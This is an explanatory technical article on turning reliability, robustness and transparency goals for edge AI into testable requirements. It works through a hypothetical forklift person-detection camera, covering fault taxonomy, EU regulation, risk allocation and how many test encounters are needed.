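# Dependability and trustworthiness requirements for edge AI: setting and testing reliability, robustness and transparency targets

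## Edge AI, dependability and the terms used to specify it

Edge AI is machine learning that runs on or next to the device that collects the data, without needing a remote server for each result. Examples include phones that transcribe speech on their own chip, heart monitors that flag an irregular beat, and cameras that slow or stop a vehicle. The usual alternative is to send the data to a data centre and wait for an answer, which takes time and bandwidth and fails when the connection drops. Running the model on the device removes that wait, but the model then operates on a small processor exposed to heat and dirt, with nobody monitoring it, instead of in a controlled server room.

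Buyers and regulators want edge AI devices to be reliable, robust and transparent, but these terms are too vague to test on their own. A tester first needs a fixed definition of each term, then a quantity to measure, the conditions under which to measure it and a threshold for passing.

A hypothetical warehouse company illustrates these terms. It runs 200 forklifts, each with a camera system that detects people and slows the vehicle. The camera delivers 10 frames a second, so the system has 100 milliseconds (ms) to process each one. Every forklift works 2,000 hours a year and encounters a person five times an hour. Over a year, the fleet runs for 400,000 hours, encounters people 2 million times and processes about 14.4 billion frames.

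### From sensor to brake

The smallest edge devices are microcontrollers, single-chip computers that draw milliwatts and often have only kilobytes of working memory. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (2026) compares two of them: the AudioMoth, a wildlife sound recorder, has 16 kilobytes of memory and one 32 MHz core, while the Arduino Portenta H7 has 8 megabytes and two 480 MHz cores. An uncompressed 640 by 480 pixel colour image takes up about 920 kilobytes, about 56 times the AudioMoth's memory.

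Detecting people at 10 frames a second usually requires bigger hardware, such as a single-board computer with an accelerator (a chip built for neural-network arithmetic) or an embedded graphics processor like those in NVIDIA's Jetson series. *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (2026) recommends Jetson-class devices for real-time object detection and puts their power consumption at several watts. That is far above the roughly 200 milliwatts that *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* (2026) gives as the practical ceiling for most edge systems, but a forklift's large battery can supply the extra power.

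On the truck, the image sensor collects light for each frame and reads out raw values. An image processor turns these into a colour picture, and software shrinks it to the size the model takes. The model, a neural network, combines the picture with millions of stored numbers (its weights) and outputs candidate boxes, each with a score for "person". Another program drops the boxes with low scores and merges those that overlap. Control software then works out whether anyone is near the truck's path and, if so, sends the drive unit a command to slow down. A plausible split of the 100 ms, also invented, is 25 ms for capturing and preparing the picture, 45 for the network, 10 for processing the boxes, 10 for the command and 10 in reserve, so a speed test of the network alone would cover less than half of the 100 ms.

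### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers were asking when to trust a computer long before anyone put neural networks on forklifts. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined dependability as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". They gave it five attributes:

- availability: the system is ready to work correctly when someone needs it
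- reliability: it goes on working correctly without a break
- safety: it does no catastrophic harm to its users or surroundings
- integrity: nothing changes it in ways it should not be changed
- maintainability: people can repair and modify it

They also offered an alternative definition, more useful to a tester, that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Because this definition allows for some failures, a specification must state their acceptable frequency and severity for named classes of fault and a given environment.

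Setting requirements unjustifiably high is also a mistake, and Avizienis and colleagues count it among the faults a specification can contain. Their example is AAS, a planned replacement for the US air traffic control system. Its first limit on complete outages was 3 seconds a year, which the new contract of 1994 relaxed to 5 minutes a year. The attributes can also conflict. For example, a forklift that stops for every ambiguous shadow is safe but rarely available.

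The same taxonomy distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until an input or load activates them, and many errors never cause a failure. When an error does cause one component to fail, that failure becomes a fault for the next component, as when the network omits a bounding box that the braking software needs. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) still draws on this taxonomy.

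Suppose a stray particle strikes the forklift's memory chip and flips one bit of one weight. The strike is the fault, and the altered weight is the error, which stays latent because nothing reports it. The effect depends on which bit flips and where the weight is used. In a weight of 0.5, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10^38. *Multi-Partner Project* (Pagani, Cano and colleagues, 2026) reports error-injection tests on transformer networks that turn text into vectors. In those tests, mainly one part of the self-attention layer, the Value tensor, was very sensitive to single flipped bits. If the forklift's flipped bit pushes a person's score below the threshold, the camera reports a clear aisle and the truck keeps its speed. Avizienis and colleagues would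 call this a content failure, because the information is wrong, and an unsignaled failure, because there is no warning. Hardware engineers call it silent data corruption. The system keeps using the corrupted weight on every later frame until something reloads it.

Suppose the network shares its processor with a program that compresses log files, and the developers reserved no processor time for the network. That omission is the fault, and it stays dormant in tests where the log program isn't running. When the program starts, frames begin to queue, which is the error. The box around a pedestrian then arrives after 160 ms instead of 100 ms, which is the failure. The box is in the right place, so this is purely a timing failure, but at 3 metres a second the truck has rolled another 18 centimetres. Avizienis and colleagues point out that load-dependent faults are hard to reproduce, and a developer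 who reruns the same frames at a desk may well find nothing wrong.

A worker crouches behind a roll of reflective foil, a scene unlike anything in the training pictures. Every chip works and the result arrives on time, but the network's internal values are wrong (the error), so the score is too low and the truck drives on (the failure). The fault is harder to locate. It could be in the training data, which lacked crouching people, or in the operating domain, the written list of conditions under which the system is meant to work, if its writers forgot about foil. The 2004 taxonomy allows for this, since a service that complies with its specification but is still unacceptable reveals a fault in the specification. Its terms fit learned models somewhat loosely here, because no line of code contains the defect and choosing which cause to blame takes judgment.

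Some standards put "error" before "fault". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error in software and an error can be a human action. For example, a programmer's slip is an error and the resulting bug is a fault. The 2004 order suits edge devices better because it has a word for the particle strike itself. An incident log that mixes the two orders will be nearly useless.

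### Reliability, robustness, transparency and trustworthiness

**Reliability** is the probability of correct service over a stated time or number of demands, under stated conditions. The international standards vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC, 2022) gives two definitions. The cybersecurity definition is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", which gives a tester little to measure. The systems definition is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions.

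The same system can have very different reliability figures depending on the interval they cover. *Dependable Connectivity for Industrial Wireless Communication Networks* (2026) defines reliability as the probability of running without failure from time 0 to time t, and notes that it approaches zero as t grows. If a forklift misses one encounter in 10,000, and misses are independent of each other, its reliability over n encounters is (1 − 0.0001)^n. This is 99.6% over an eight-hour shift with 40 encounters and about 37% over a year with 10,000.

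**Robustness** is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions differ from those used in training and ordinary testing. How far they may differ is disputed. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from the ISO/IEC committee on AI, quotes the AI terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989, which requires a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". ISO/IEC changed "any" to "a variety of" in its trustworthiness vocabulary of the same year. This change matters because a team can list a variety of circumstances and test each one, but no finite set of tests can establish performance under any circumstances.

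The US standards institute NIST adopted the milder wording for robustness in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising. It then widened the idea again to include unanticipated uses, in which the system should at least keep potential harm to people small. Avizienis and colleagues used "robustness" to mean dependability with respect to external faults, which would include a power surge. A contract that asks for "robustness" without listing conditions could mean any of these.

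**Transparency** is the availability of the information that users, operators and auditors need to understand, check and correctly use a system. The definition in ISO/IEC 22989 is similar, and its notes include limitations, design choices and data sources among the things to disclose. The testing guideline ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 instead defines transparency as the level of access to the algorithm and the data. A supplier could meet that definition by handing over every weight and training image without telling the forklift driver that the camera misses people in the cold store. NIST also separates transparency, which can show what happened, from explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached the decision and what the decision means for the user). A log of the time, score and software version for each braking decision provides transparency without explaining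 how the network works internally.

**Trustworthiness** is the ability to meet stated requirements in a way that others can check. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. *Report on Edge AI functional and non-functional requirements* (2025), from the European edge AI research network dAIEDGE, replaces expectations with requirements. It defines a trustworthy system as one that meets its functional requirements (what it does) and non-functional requirements (how well, how fast, how safely) in a way that a person or a tool can check. dAIEDGE also defines dependability for real-time edge systems as providing services that users can trust within a time period.

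Replacing expectations with written requirements makes testing possible, since nobody can verify an expectation that nobody wrote down. But if the requirements omit the crouching worker, a forklift can pass every check and still be unsafe for the people around it. NIST would object to this narrower definition, because it calls trustworthiness "a social concept" that is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Avizienis and colleagues, by contrast, judged dependability and trustworthiness essentially equivalent in their goals. The dAIEDGE definition is the most practical for writing and testing requirements, provided that somebody keeps checking whether the list is complete. The ISO/IEC vocabulary was written for every field that uses information technology, so it contains no thresholds or conditions for edge devices, and each project has to set its own.

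### When use departs from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If x is the picture and y is the correct label ("person" or "no person"), the training data has a joint distribution p(x, y), which can change in several ways when the model is in use.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), that leaves the correct label for each picture unchanged. For example, new warehouse lamps or dust on the lens may change how the pictures look, but a person in them should still be labelled as a person.

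The frequency of each class may change, which is called label shift. Suppose the network raises an alarm on 99% of frames with a person and 1% of frames without one. By day, people appear in 2% of frames, and about 67% of alarms are correct. On a quiet night shift, people appear in 0.2% of frames, and only about 17% of alarms are correct, although the network's error rates for each type of frame are the same. With so many false alarms, the drivers may start to ignore them.

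In concept shift, the relation between input and label, p(y | x), changes. For example, the training labels might mark a driver seated in another forklift as part of the vehicle. If the company decides after an accident that the truck must slow down for seated drivers too, the same images now need a different label.

Some of these changes are easier to notice than others. New lamps change the brightness of the pictures, and a change in class frequency often changes the number of alarms. The new rule about seated drivers does not affect the pictures, so only fresh labels would reveal it.

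### What the edge changes

Fresh labels are scarce on edge devices. A person checking one frame every five seconds without a break would need more than 2,200 years to check one year of the fleet's frames. The device also keeps few of those frames and may have no good link for sending them. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, list intermittent connectivity among the distinguishing features of edge systems and say it leads to less central logging and a need for autonomous operation. The forklift, for example, must be able to brake when the warehouse network is down.

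Their list also includes physical exposure, limited computing power, memory and energy, and a mixture of hardware and software that complicates patching. A data centre can add servers when the load grows, but the forklift's memory and power limits are fixed at the factory, and its programs have to share what is available. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) reports that shared off-chip memory also limits graphics processors, however fast their arithmetic is. Physical exposure means that somebody can tamper with the device and that it gets wet, shaken and hot. Protections against these hazards, such as encryption or a second copy of the network, use the same limited resources.

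To fit a network into that budget, engineers usually quantize it, which means storing its numbers and computing with them at lower precision, for example as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 32-bit floating point (FP32). An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values. The conversion tool sets a step size, say 0.01, divides each weight by it and rounds, so that 0.4237 becomes 42, which stands for 0.42. A network of 10 million weights shrinks from 40 megabytes to 10, but nearly every number carries a rounding error of up to half a step, and anything above 1.27 is reduced to 1.27 because 127 is the largest signed 8-bit integer. Engineers can only determine how much accuracy is lost by measuring it on the device.

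A compiler then translates the network into instructions for one particular chip, merging neighbouring steps, reordering arithmetic and replacing operations that the chip lacks. Accelerators can be restrictive, and *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* warns of limits on operators, precision and model conversion. Even without quantization, two chips can return slightly different scores for the same frame, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition.

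Edge AI uses many different chips and compilers. Pagani and colleagues describe an online test laboratory that offers Raspberry Pi and Jetson boards, several families of microcontroller and other accelerators, along with toolchains such as TensorFlow Lite, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. A build is the exact compiled model, runtime software and settings installed on a device. If the company bought its 200 forklifts in three batches, each with a different processor, one trained network becomes three builds. A test result applies only to the build tested, so each of the three needs its own tests.

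## From laws and hazards to a testable requirement

A tester deciding whether the forklift's camera passes needs a numerical threshold, and no European law or international standard provides one. The laws require manufacturers to control risks and choose suitable metrics, and the standards describe methods for doing so. The manufacturer has to work out the thresholds itself, starting from the ways people in the warehouse could be hurt.

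### Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. For these systems, Article 9 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so it has to set the pass mark before running the test. Article 9 doesn't specify any thresholds or give a figure for acceptable risk.

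Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. A camera that misses one person in 100 and a camera that misses one in 100,000 could both fit this wording, depending on what else protects the people nearby. (Articles 12 and 13 add duties on logging and on information for users.)

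EU legislators postponed these duties in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the text on EUR-Lex, Articles 9 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The earlier date covers an edge camera that picks known faces out of a crowd, and the later one covers a heart monitor that needs outside assessment. Both dates are fixed, regardless of when the supporting standards appear (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

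Those standards were the main reason for the delay. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request) can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reported that the relevant standards were still unfinished when negotiators reached their deal in May 2026. They include a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and a manufacturer should check that its reference has been published before relying on it. Because the standard has to cover products as different as recruitment software and lifts, the final version will probably prescribe how to choose and measure a metric but leave manufacturers to set their own targets, such as the acceptable miss rate for a forklift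 camera.

### Machinery after the 2026 Omnibus

The Omnibus also changed which law governs the forklift. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections, and only products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to the consolidated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a rule on real-world testing and some closing provisions still apply to Section B products. Articles 9 and 15 therefore no longer bind the maker of a forklift camera directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, through delegated acts (secondary laws that the Commission adopts itself). These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

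The change was contentious. Caroli reports that the European Parliament had wanted to exempt all the regulated product sectors, including toys and medical devices. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece from August 2026, argues that the move leaves machinery in a "two-year limbo". It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The postponement causes most of this limbo. Had machinery stayed in Section A, Articles 9 and 15 would have applied to it on the same day in August 2028. The move to Section B makes things worse only if the delegated acts come late or are weaker than the articles they replace.

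In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation sets its own requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, gives the regulation's start date as 20 January 2027 and stresses that its essential health and safety requirements apply in full even without harmonised standards on AI. These requirements include safe and reliable control systems, but they don't specify a miss rate either.

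Some safety components also need assessment by an outside body, including those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This phrase could mean only models that keep learning in use, or any function whose behaviour came from training, so it is unclear whether it covers a network whose weights never change after it leaves the factory. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations, including FEM, which represents makers of materials-handling equipment, considered the question unsettled. They asked for a delay of at least 24 months for the AI provisions, which the European Trade Union Confederation opposed. By March 2026 the associations had dropped that part of their request.

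The answer also affects which systems must meet the AI requirements due in 2028. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a safety component is high-risk only if the product must undergo outside assessment, and the delegated acts will cover only high-risk systems. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen networks, the forklift's camera could be exempt from both the assessment and the new requirements, unless another entry in the Machinery Regulation's list applies to it.

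For now, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to also take account of the state of science and technology.

### What the technical standards offer

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, and its standards do set numerical limits. ISO 13849-1, which covers machine control systems, ranks safety functions by performance levels from a to e. At level d, the probability of a dangerous hardware failure must be below one in a million per hour. Over the forklift fleet's 400,000 hours a year, that allows an average of fewer than 0.4 such failures.

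If a camera misses one encounter in 1,000 and there are five encounters an hour, it misses 0.005 people per hour, which is 5,000 times the limit for level d. The comparison is rough, because the hourly limit is for hardware that breaks at random, and the standard handles design errors through rules for the development process. A network that overlooks a crouching worker has no broken part or faulty line of code, so neither the limit nor the rules cover this failure well.

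ISO and IEC set out to fill this gap with TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). According to its introduction, there is "limited information on specification, design, and verification of functionally safe AI systems". Engineers can show that a model of a function meets functional safety requirements if they understand the scientific relationship between the function's inputs and outputs. Often no scientific model of that relationship exists, as with the relationship between an image's pixels and the people in it. The report covers the derivation of acceptance criteria, the choice of AI metrics and the link between data distributions and hazard analysis, but as a technical report it sets no requirements.

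Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts, containing requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is developing the series, which covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in a system that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing or checking safety functions. The forklift's network is an example of the first use. If a conventional laser scanner could stop the truck whatever the network's output, the truck would also be an example of the second. The series was still in preparation in 2026, and the comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April that year.

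ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and explains how to derive safety requirements for an AI component from vehicle-level hazards. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. It sets no universal miss rate, and warehouse forklifts are outside its scope. Its method still suits them well, because failing to detect a person is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 describes.

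### Hazards and the operating domain

The derivation starts with a list of ways in which the system could contribute to harm. All the figures for the forklift from here on are invented. Its team might begin with these hazards:

- The network misses a person, or the command to slow down comes too late, and the truck hits them.
- The network reports a person who isn't there, the truck brakes sharply and its load falls.
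- Drivers get used to the camera and watch the aisle less carefully.
- Dirt covers the lens, and the driver assumes that the camera still works.

Each hazard leads to a different requirement. Listing the hazards also helps the team avoid the common mistake of limiting only misses. A truck that crawls all day never misses anyone, so the team also sets a limit of one unnecessary slow-down per operating hour, which still allows 400,000 a year across the fleet.

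Next, the team writes the operating domain. Every entry needs a unit or a visible boundary, so that a tester can reproduce the condition and a site manager can recognise it:

- truck speed up to 3 metres a second
- light from 50 lux, a dim aisle, up to direct sun at the loading doors
- temperatures from −25 °C in the cold store to 40 °C
- people who stand, walk, crouch or kneel, with up to half of the body hidden
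- dust on up to 10% of the lens

The list does not include outdoor rain, so the team needs a rule for when a truck drives out into the yard, such as a lower speed limit.

The number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. Four levels of light, four postures, three degrees of concealment and two states of the lens make 96. Nobody can stage thousands of encounters in each of them, so the team picks slices where the hazard analysis suggests problems: a crouching person in dim light, a half-hidden person at the end of a rack, a dusty lens, and the minute after a truck leaves the cold store, when the lens may fog up. The team has to fix this list before testing starts. Otherwise, it could drop a slice with poor results without reporting it.

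### Dividing the tolerable risk

Management, ideally together with the workers who walk the aisles, then has to decide how much risk is tolerable. This decision can't be derived from an engineering method. Suppose they settle on at most one collision with a person every 25 years across the whole fleet, or 0.04 a year. The engineers divide this limit among the camera, the other safeguards and the drivers.

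| Stage | Share that gets through | Events left per year |
|---|---|---|
| A truck encounters a person | – | 2,000,000 |
| Barriers and one-way aisles fail to keep them off a collision course | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |
| The camera misses the person | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| The driver fails to brake in time | 1 in 50 | 0.4 |
| A separate laser scanner fails to stop the truck | 1 in 10 | 0.04 |

This gives the camera its limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters. Over 2,000,000 encounters, that limit permits 2,000 misses a year, or ten for each truck. Most would be harmless because the truck would not be heading for the person, but about 20 would lead to collisions if the camera were the truck's only safeguard. To keep collisions within 0.04 a year on its own, the camera could miss only 1 encounter in 500,000, and no affordable test could demonstrate that.

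Multiplying the rows is valid only if each share holds for the cases remaining after the rows above it. This condition is hard to meet. Poor light makes a person hard for both the camera and the driver to see, and people who step out of blind corners are both more likely to be on a collision course and harder to detect. Drivers who trust the camera may also react late when it fails. If the driver fails to brake in 1 of 5 such cases instead of 1 of 50, the fleet has 0.4 collisions a year, or one every two and a half years.

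The driver's share therefore needs evidence, as the camera's does. The company could run a closed-track trial in which testers switch off the camera without telling the driver, push a dummy into the truck's path and record how often the driver brakes in time.

### Encounters and frames

The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to encounters, but developers usually measure a network's performance per frame. To connect the two, the team has to define a miss. A truck that travels at 3 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop. It covers another 1.2 metres during the 0.4 seconds needed for image processing and brake response. The team rounds the total of 3.45 metres up to 4 for safety. An encounter therefore counts as a miss if the drive unit has received no command to slow down by the time the person is 4 metres away. At this speed, no camera can help the truck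 stop in time for someone who steps out 2 metres ahead, so those encounters need a different safeguard, such as a speed limit at corners.

If the camera first has a clear view of the person at 8 metres, the truck takes 1.33 seconds to close the distance to 4 metres, and the camera delivers 13 frames in that time. Assume that a single detection is enough to trigger the command. If the network misses a person in a share p of frames, the chance of missing all 13 would be p^13 if misses were independent from frame to frame. With p at 3%, that would be about 1 in 10^20, and the camera would seem perfect.

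This calculation assumes that misses in different frames are independent. But the 13 frames show the same person in the same light, behind the same roll of foil, a tenth of a second apart, so whatever made the network miss the person in one frame is usually still there in the next.

Suppose that 99% of encounters are easy, with a miss rate of 2% per frame, and 1% are hard, with a miss rate of 95% per frame. The average over all frames is 2.9%, close to the figure above. In the easy encounters, the network practically never misses all 13 frames. In the hard ones, it misses all 13 with a probability of 0.95^13, or 51%. Overall, it misses about 5 encounters in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.51), which is five times the limit and more than 10,000 misses a year. Even this model underestimates the misses, because it treats the frames within a hard encounter as independent.

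Slow encounters also dominate frame averages. A worker who stands in full view for a minute contributes 600 frames, while one who appears at the end of a rack may contribute only five before the deadline. A team can raise its frame score considerably by collecting more footage of people standing still. For these reasons, the requirement has to count encounters, and the team has to measure the rate directly on whole encounters. Frame scores remain useful for comparing versions of a network during development.

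### Writing the requirement

A testable requirement has five parts: a quantity, a condition, a threshold, a confidence level and a test method. "Detects people reliably" has none of them, so the forklift team rewrites it as "misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000, at 95% confidence, in every listed slice". The quantity is the share of missed encounters, as defined above, the slices are the conditions, and the threshold is 1 in 1,000. At 95% confidence, a camera whose true miss rate is above the threshold would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Achieving that confidence takes thousands of test encounters in each slice. For the test method, the team specifies staged encounters with dummies, using the production truck and the build the company intends to release.

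The words "in every listed slice" make the requirement much stricter. Suppose crouching workers make up 1% of encounters, and the camera misses 1 in 20 of them and 1 in 5,000 of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is then 0.7 in 1,000, comfortably within the limit, even though anyone who crouches is in considerable danger.

The same template works for the other properties, as these invented examples show.

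| Property | Untestable | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The camera detects people reliably. | The camera misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000, at 95% confidence, in every listed slice, in staged encounters on the production truck. |
| Robustness | The camera copes with dirt. | With dust on 30% of the lens, three times the limit of the operating domain, the camera misses at most 5 encounters in 1,000, at 95% confidence, in staged encounters. |
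| Timing | The system reacts in real time. | At 40 °C and with all other programs running, at least 99.9% of frames take no more than 100 ms from exposure to command, at 95% confidence, over repeated eight-hour runs. |
| Transparency | Drivers understand the system's limits. | After the standard training, at least 90% of drivers can name every condition in which the camera may miss people, at 95% confidence, in a written test of randomly chosen drivers. |

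The untestable versions still record what people want, and a team can keep them as headings above the requirements that make them precise.

### Targets that compete

Each requirement in the table might be achievable on its own, but on a forklift they all share the same chip, and the earlier split of the 100 ms leaves only 10 ms in reserve.

To find half-hidden people at a distance, the developers might double the picture's width and height. The network would then have four times as many pixels to process, and its running time would grow from 45 ms to roughly 180 ms, well past the deadline. To catch corrupted weights, they might run a second copy of the network and compare the results, which adds 45 ms and doubles the memory for weights. Quantization to INT8 might halve the running time, so both copies would fit into the original 45 ms, but the rounding could push the miss rate above its limit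 in the dim slices. Running the chip at a higher clock speed saves time but uses more energy and produces more heat, and a hot chip in a sealed housing may slow down to avoid damage.

Transparency uses resources too. Uncompressed pictures of 640 by 480 pixels take up about 265 gigabytes over an eight-hour shift. If the device keeps only five seconds around each of the shift's 40 encounters, it needs under 2 gigabytes. But a recorder that starts only when the network detects someone will keep no pictures of the people the network misses, so the recorder needs another trigger, such as the driver's brake pedal.

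The score threshold for "person" adds no computing time, but lowering it reduces misses and causes more unnecessary slow-downs. The team has set limits for both misses and unnecessary slow-downs.

Some of these conflicts are better solved outside the device. If the truck travels at 2 metres a second instead of 3, it stops within 1.8 metres instead of 3.45, including the distance it covers during the 0.4-second delay. The network then has more time to detect people and doesn't have to detect them from as far away, which may save more lives than a better chip. Deliveries will be slower, so the warehouse manager has to take part in the decision.

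The specification should say which target the device may miss first when it can't meet them all. For example, it should stop saving pictures before it drops a frame. The specification should also require one build to meet all the targets at once. A supplier that measures accuracy with the FP32 network on a workstation and speed with the INT8 network on the truck has shown only that two different builds each meet one requirement.

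### Research on specification, and false precision

Researchers have published many principles for trustworthy AI but much less on how to turn them into requirements. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, call this step "underexplored" and propose combining two existing methods. With PerSpecML, a team considers 60 concerns connected with 28 tasks, from the perspectives of system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. AMDiRE provides structured documents for recording the context, the requirements and the system, and who is responsible for each. In their example, a team building software to screen job applications uses PerSpecML to find concerns such as fairness and explainability, and AMDiRE to decide which document each concern belongs in.

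Their paper sets out a vision, and they have not yet tested the combination in practice. For the forklift, such a checklist could prompt somebody to ask about night shifts or the drivers' training before the hazard list is final, but it would not produce the numbers. The paper's sample entry for robustness requires the system to perform under "input perturbations" without giving their size or a pass mark. Its entry for explainability requires a plain-language explanation for each decision. That is easier to check, although a tester could confirm only that an explanation exists, not that anyone understands it.

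A figure such as 1 in 1,000 can suggest that the team knows more than it does. Nobody has measured the driver's 1 in 50. The 95% confidence covers only chance variation in sampling, not the possibility that real workers look different from dummies or that the list of slices omits an important one. TR 5469 has a clause on this difficulty, headed "Non-existence of an a priori specification". Developers often train a network because they can't write down in full what it should do, and setting a threshold doesn't supply the missing specification. A team under pressure may also tune its camera to the listed slices and neglect the rest of the warehouse.

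These are good reasons to be suspicious of the numbers, but leaving them out would be worse. A company that releases the camera accepts some miss rate whether or not anyone writes it down, and nobody can test or dispute an unwritten rate. It is more helpful to record where each figure came from (a measurement, a standard or a guess) and how strongly the result depends on it. In the forklift's risk table, a wrong guess about drivers can mean ten times as many collisions, so a trial with drivers is more useful than a slightly better estimate of the camera's miss rate.

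The objection is more serious for the risk table than for the test threshold. The camera's limit is a decision, and staged encounters can show whether a build meets it under the listed conditions. But the figure of 0.04 collisions a year is a prediction that the company can hardly check from accident records. If collisions happen independently, a fleet ten times as dangerous as planned, with 0.4 collisions a year, still has a 14% chance of five years without any. The company can check the middle of the table much sooner, because a camera at its limit would fail to detect about 20 people on a collision course every year, and most of those failures should show up as hard braking by the driver.

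## How many tests a requirement needs

The forklift team must show, at 95% confidence, that its camera misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000, the limit it derived from its risk table. A short calculation gives the number of encounters to stage. It is harder to ensure that they count as separate trials and resemble real warehouse encounters.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the camera misses each encounter with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no miss in n encounters is then (1 − p)^n. To reject a miss rate of p or more at confidence C, the team picks n so that a camera with miss rate p would get through without a miss at most 1 − C of the time:

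(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C, which means n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and C = 95%, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 encounters without a miss. At 95% confidence, n is close to 3 divided by p. The 95% is not the probability that a camera that passes meets the limit.

The test can also reject good cameras. A camera that misses only 1 encounter in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 2,995 encounters. The team can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows a few misses.

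| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a camera missing 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 99% |

### Frames, people and days

At 10 frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames are five minutes of video. A truck encounters a person every 12 minutes on average, so those frames probably show one encounter or none.

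Frames from the same encounter also tend to fail together. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes such clustering with two parameters: x, the probability of a failure, and λ, the probability that the next result after a failure is also a failure. The correlation between successive results is (λ − x)/(1 − x), which is zero when λ equals x. In the earlier example of easy and hard encounters, the network misses 2.9% of all frames, but after a missed frame it misses the next frame of the same encounter 32% of the time, so the correlation is 0.3.

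Whole encounters can cluster too. Suppose 30 volunteers each walk in front of the truck 100 times. If the camera has trouble detecting one volunteer's dark jacket, the problem recurs in all 100 of that person's walks. Survey statisticians approximate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of encounters, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between encounters with the same person. With ρ at 0.05, the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 504 independent ones, and a test without a miss supports a limit of only 6 in 1,000. With ten walks per person, the team would need about 4,340 encounters and 435 people to match the full 2,995 independent encounters. Encounters from the same site or the same day cluster in the same way, so testing in a second warehouse is usually more informative than testing for another week in the first.

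The team also cannot estimate ρ from a test without misses, because there are no misses to compare. It has to take ρ from earlier, worse versions of the network, or make a pessimistic assumption such as counting each person on each day as one trial.

### The price of slices

The requirement applies in every listed slice, so each slice needs its own 2,995 encounters. If each encounter takes two minutes to stage, one slice takes about 100 hours and 12 slices take about 1,200. Testing all 96 combinations of light, posture, concealment and lens would take nearly 9,600 hours.

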